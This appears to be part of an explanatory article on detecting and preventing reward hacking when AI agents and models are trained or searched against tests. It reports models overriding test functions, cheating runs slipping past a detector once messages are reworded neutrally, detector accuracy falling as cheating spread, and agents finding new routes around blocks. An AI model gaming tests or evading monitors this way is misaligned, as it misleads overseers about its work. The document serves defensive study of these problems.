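Belenky and colleagues trained a 14-million-parameter network to detect cheating from an agent's recorded messages, commands and results. They measured detectors by AUC, the chance that a detector ranks a random cheating run above a random honest one. The network scored 0.947 and a GPT-5.4 judge scored 0.951. They estimate, but did not measure, that the network costs about 10,000 times less per run than the judge.

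The network depends heavily on what the agent writes about its own work. Without the agent's messages, the network's AUC dropped to 0.62, and a version trained without them reached only 0.76. Rewording the messages in neutral language, while leaving the commands unchanged, let 7 of 30 cheating runs escape detection. In an artificial sequence, changing one token moved the estimated probability of cheating from 0.3% to 88%. The cheating runs used for training came from agents that had been told to cheat, so the network may do worse on agents that start cheating unprompted. The network seems useful for choosing which runs a person or a larger model should read.

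### Running the final tests once

Once someone has read the program and found no reason to reject it, the untouched tests can show whether it is good enough. The pass mark and the number of tests should be fixed in advance. If the program passes on all 300 random inputs in a final set, the claim of a failure rate below 1% is now justified, because the search could not select for these inputs.

The final test is no longer valid if someone corrects the program after seeing the results and runs the same tests again. Those results shaped the correction, so the corrected program needs new tests. A published result should include how many candidates the search scored, how often anyone consulted the held-out tests, and how many programs were run on the final test. Without these numbers, a reader can't tell whether the score came from a single program or was the best of 50.

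### Using a detector during training

Reinforcement learning makes an exploit more common, so catching it only at the end may waste the whole run. One option is to check each answer for cheating during training, then either subtract a penalty from a flagged answer's reward or discard the answer so that it doesn't affect the model.

An experiment with Qwen3-4B, a small language model, compared these interventions on programming problems. The model could replace the function that tested its code by defining another with the same name. It almost never did this before training, but after 200 steps of GRPO without an intervention, it did so 79% of the time.

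With a perfectly accurate detector, the cheating rate fell to about zero using penalties and 0.9% using screening. The model also solved more problems than it did after training without the loophole. Less accurate detectors still worked in many runs, but false alarms reduced how much the model learned. Penalties prevented cheating more reliably than screening but did slightly more damage to learning.

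A detector can be right 90% of the time and still leave cheating worthwhile. In this experiment, a correct program earned 3.5 points, an honest but wrong one earned 0.5, and the penalty was 3. If the detector catches nine cheating programs in ten, cheating earns on average

0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 3.5 = 0.8

which is more than an honest failure. Training then favours cheating on problems that the model can't solve. A penalty above 3.33 would bring the average below 0.5, but it would also punish honest programs more severely after a false alarm.

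A detector's overall accuracy was a poor guide to whether it would prevent cheating. A detector based on the network's internal signals was about 80% accurate during training, yet the penalty based on it prevented cheating in all three runs. With a detector that was 90% accurate and had artificially random errors, cheating took over in one of three runs. The kind of mistake may matter more than the number, although three runs are too few to be sure.

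Another intervention was to tell the model during training that exploiting the loophole was acceptable, then remove this instruction for testing. This gave some protection against cheating, but the results varied widely between runs.

### When a safeguard becomes part of the score

A search can learn to satisfy a safeguard as well as a test. In the Qwen runs where cheating took hold, the detectors' accuracy fell by about 16 percentage points during training. In one of them, the model's answers became unusually long, and the detector was worse at judging long answers. There were too few such runs to establish that the model had learned to evade the detector, but selection would be expected to produce such evasion. A score that includes a detector's penalty is still a proxy for the intended goal.

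The objection is strongest for a safeguard that influences which candidates survive. Suppose a detector misses 5% of gamed programs, independently each time. If it runs only after the search, on one finished program that has gamed the tests, it has a 95% chance of catching that program. If it runs during a search that produces 100 gamed programs and keeps any that pass the detector, the chance that at least one survives is over 99%.

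A detector can still be useful inside a search. The Qwen penalties often prevented cheating from taking hold, so the model had less opportunity to discover what the detector missed. Keeping the answers out of the candidate's reach differs from detecting their use, because a search can't exploit a file it can't read. It can still look for another route, as Poolside's agents did each time their developers blocked one. A proof of equivalence leaves less room for cheating, but the search can still exploit a mistake in the specification or the proof software.

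A practical safeguard is to keep at least one strong check out of the search and to choose one that works differently from the checks inside it. For example, if a language-model judge helps select candidates, the final check could compare the winner's outputs with a reference program's on random inputs. Rerunning the search whenever its winner fails weakens this check. If the check misses 5% of gamed programs and ten reruns each produce a gamed winner, there is about a 40% chance that at least one will pass.
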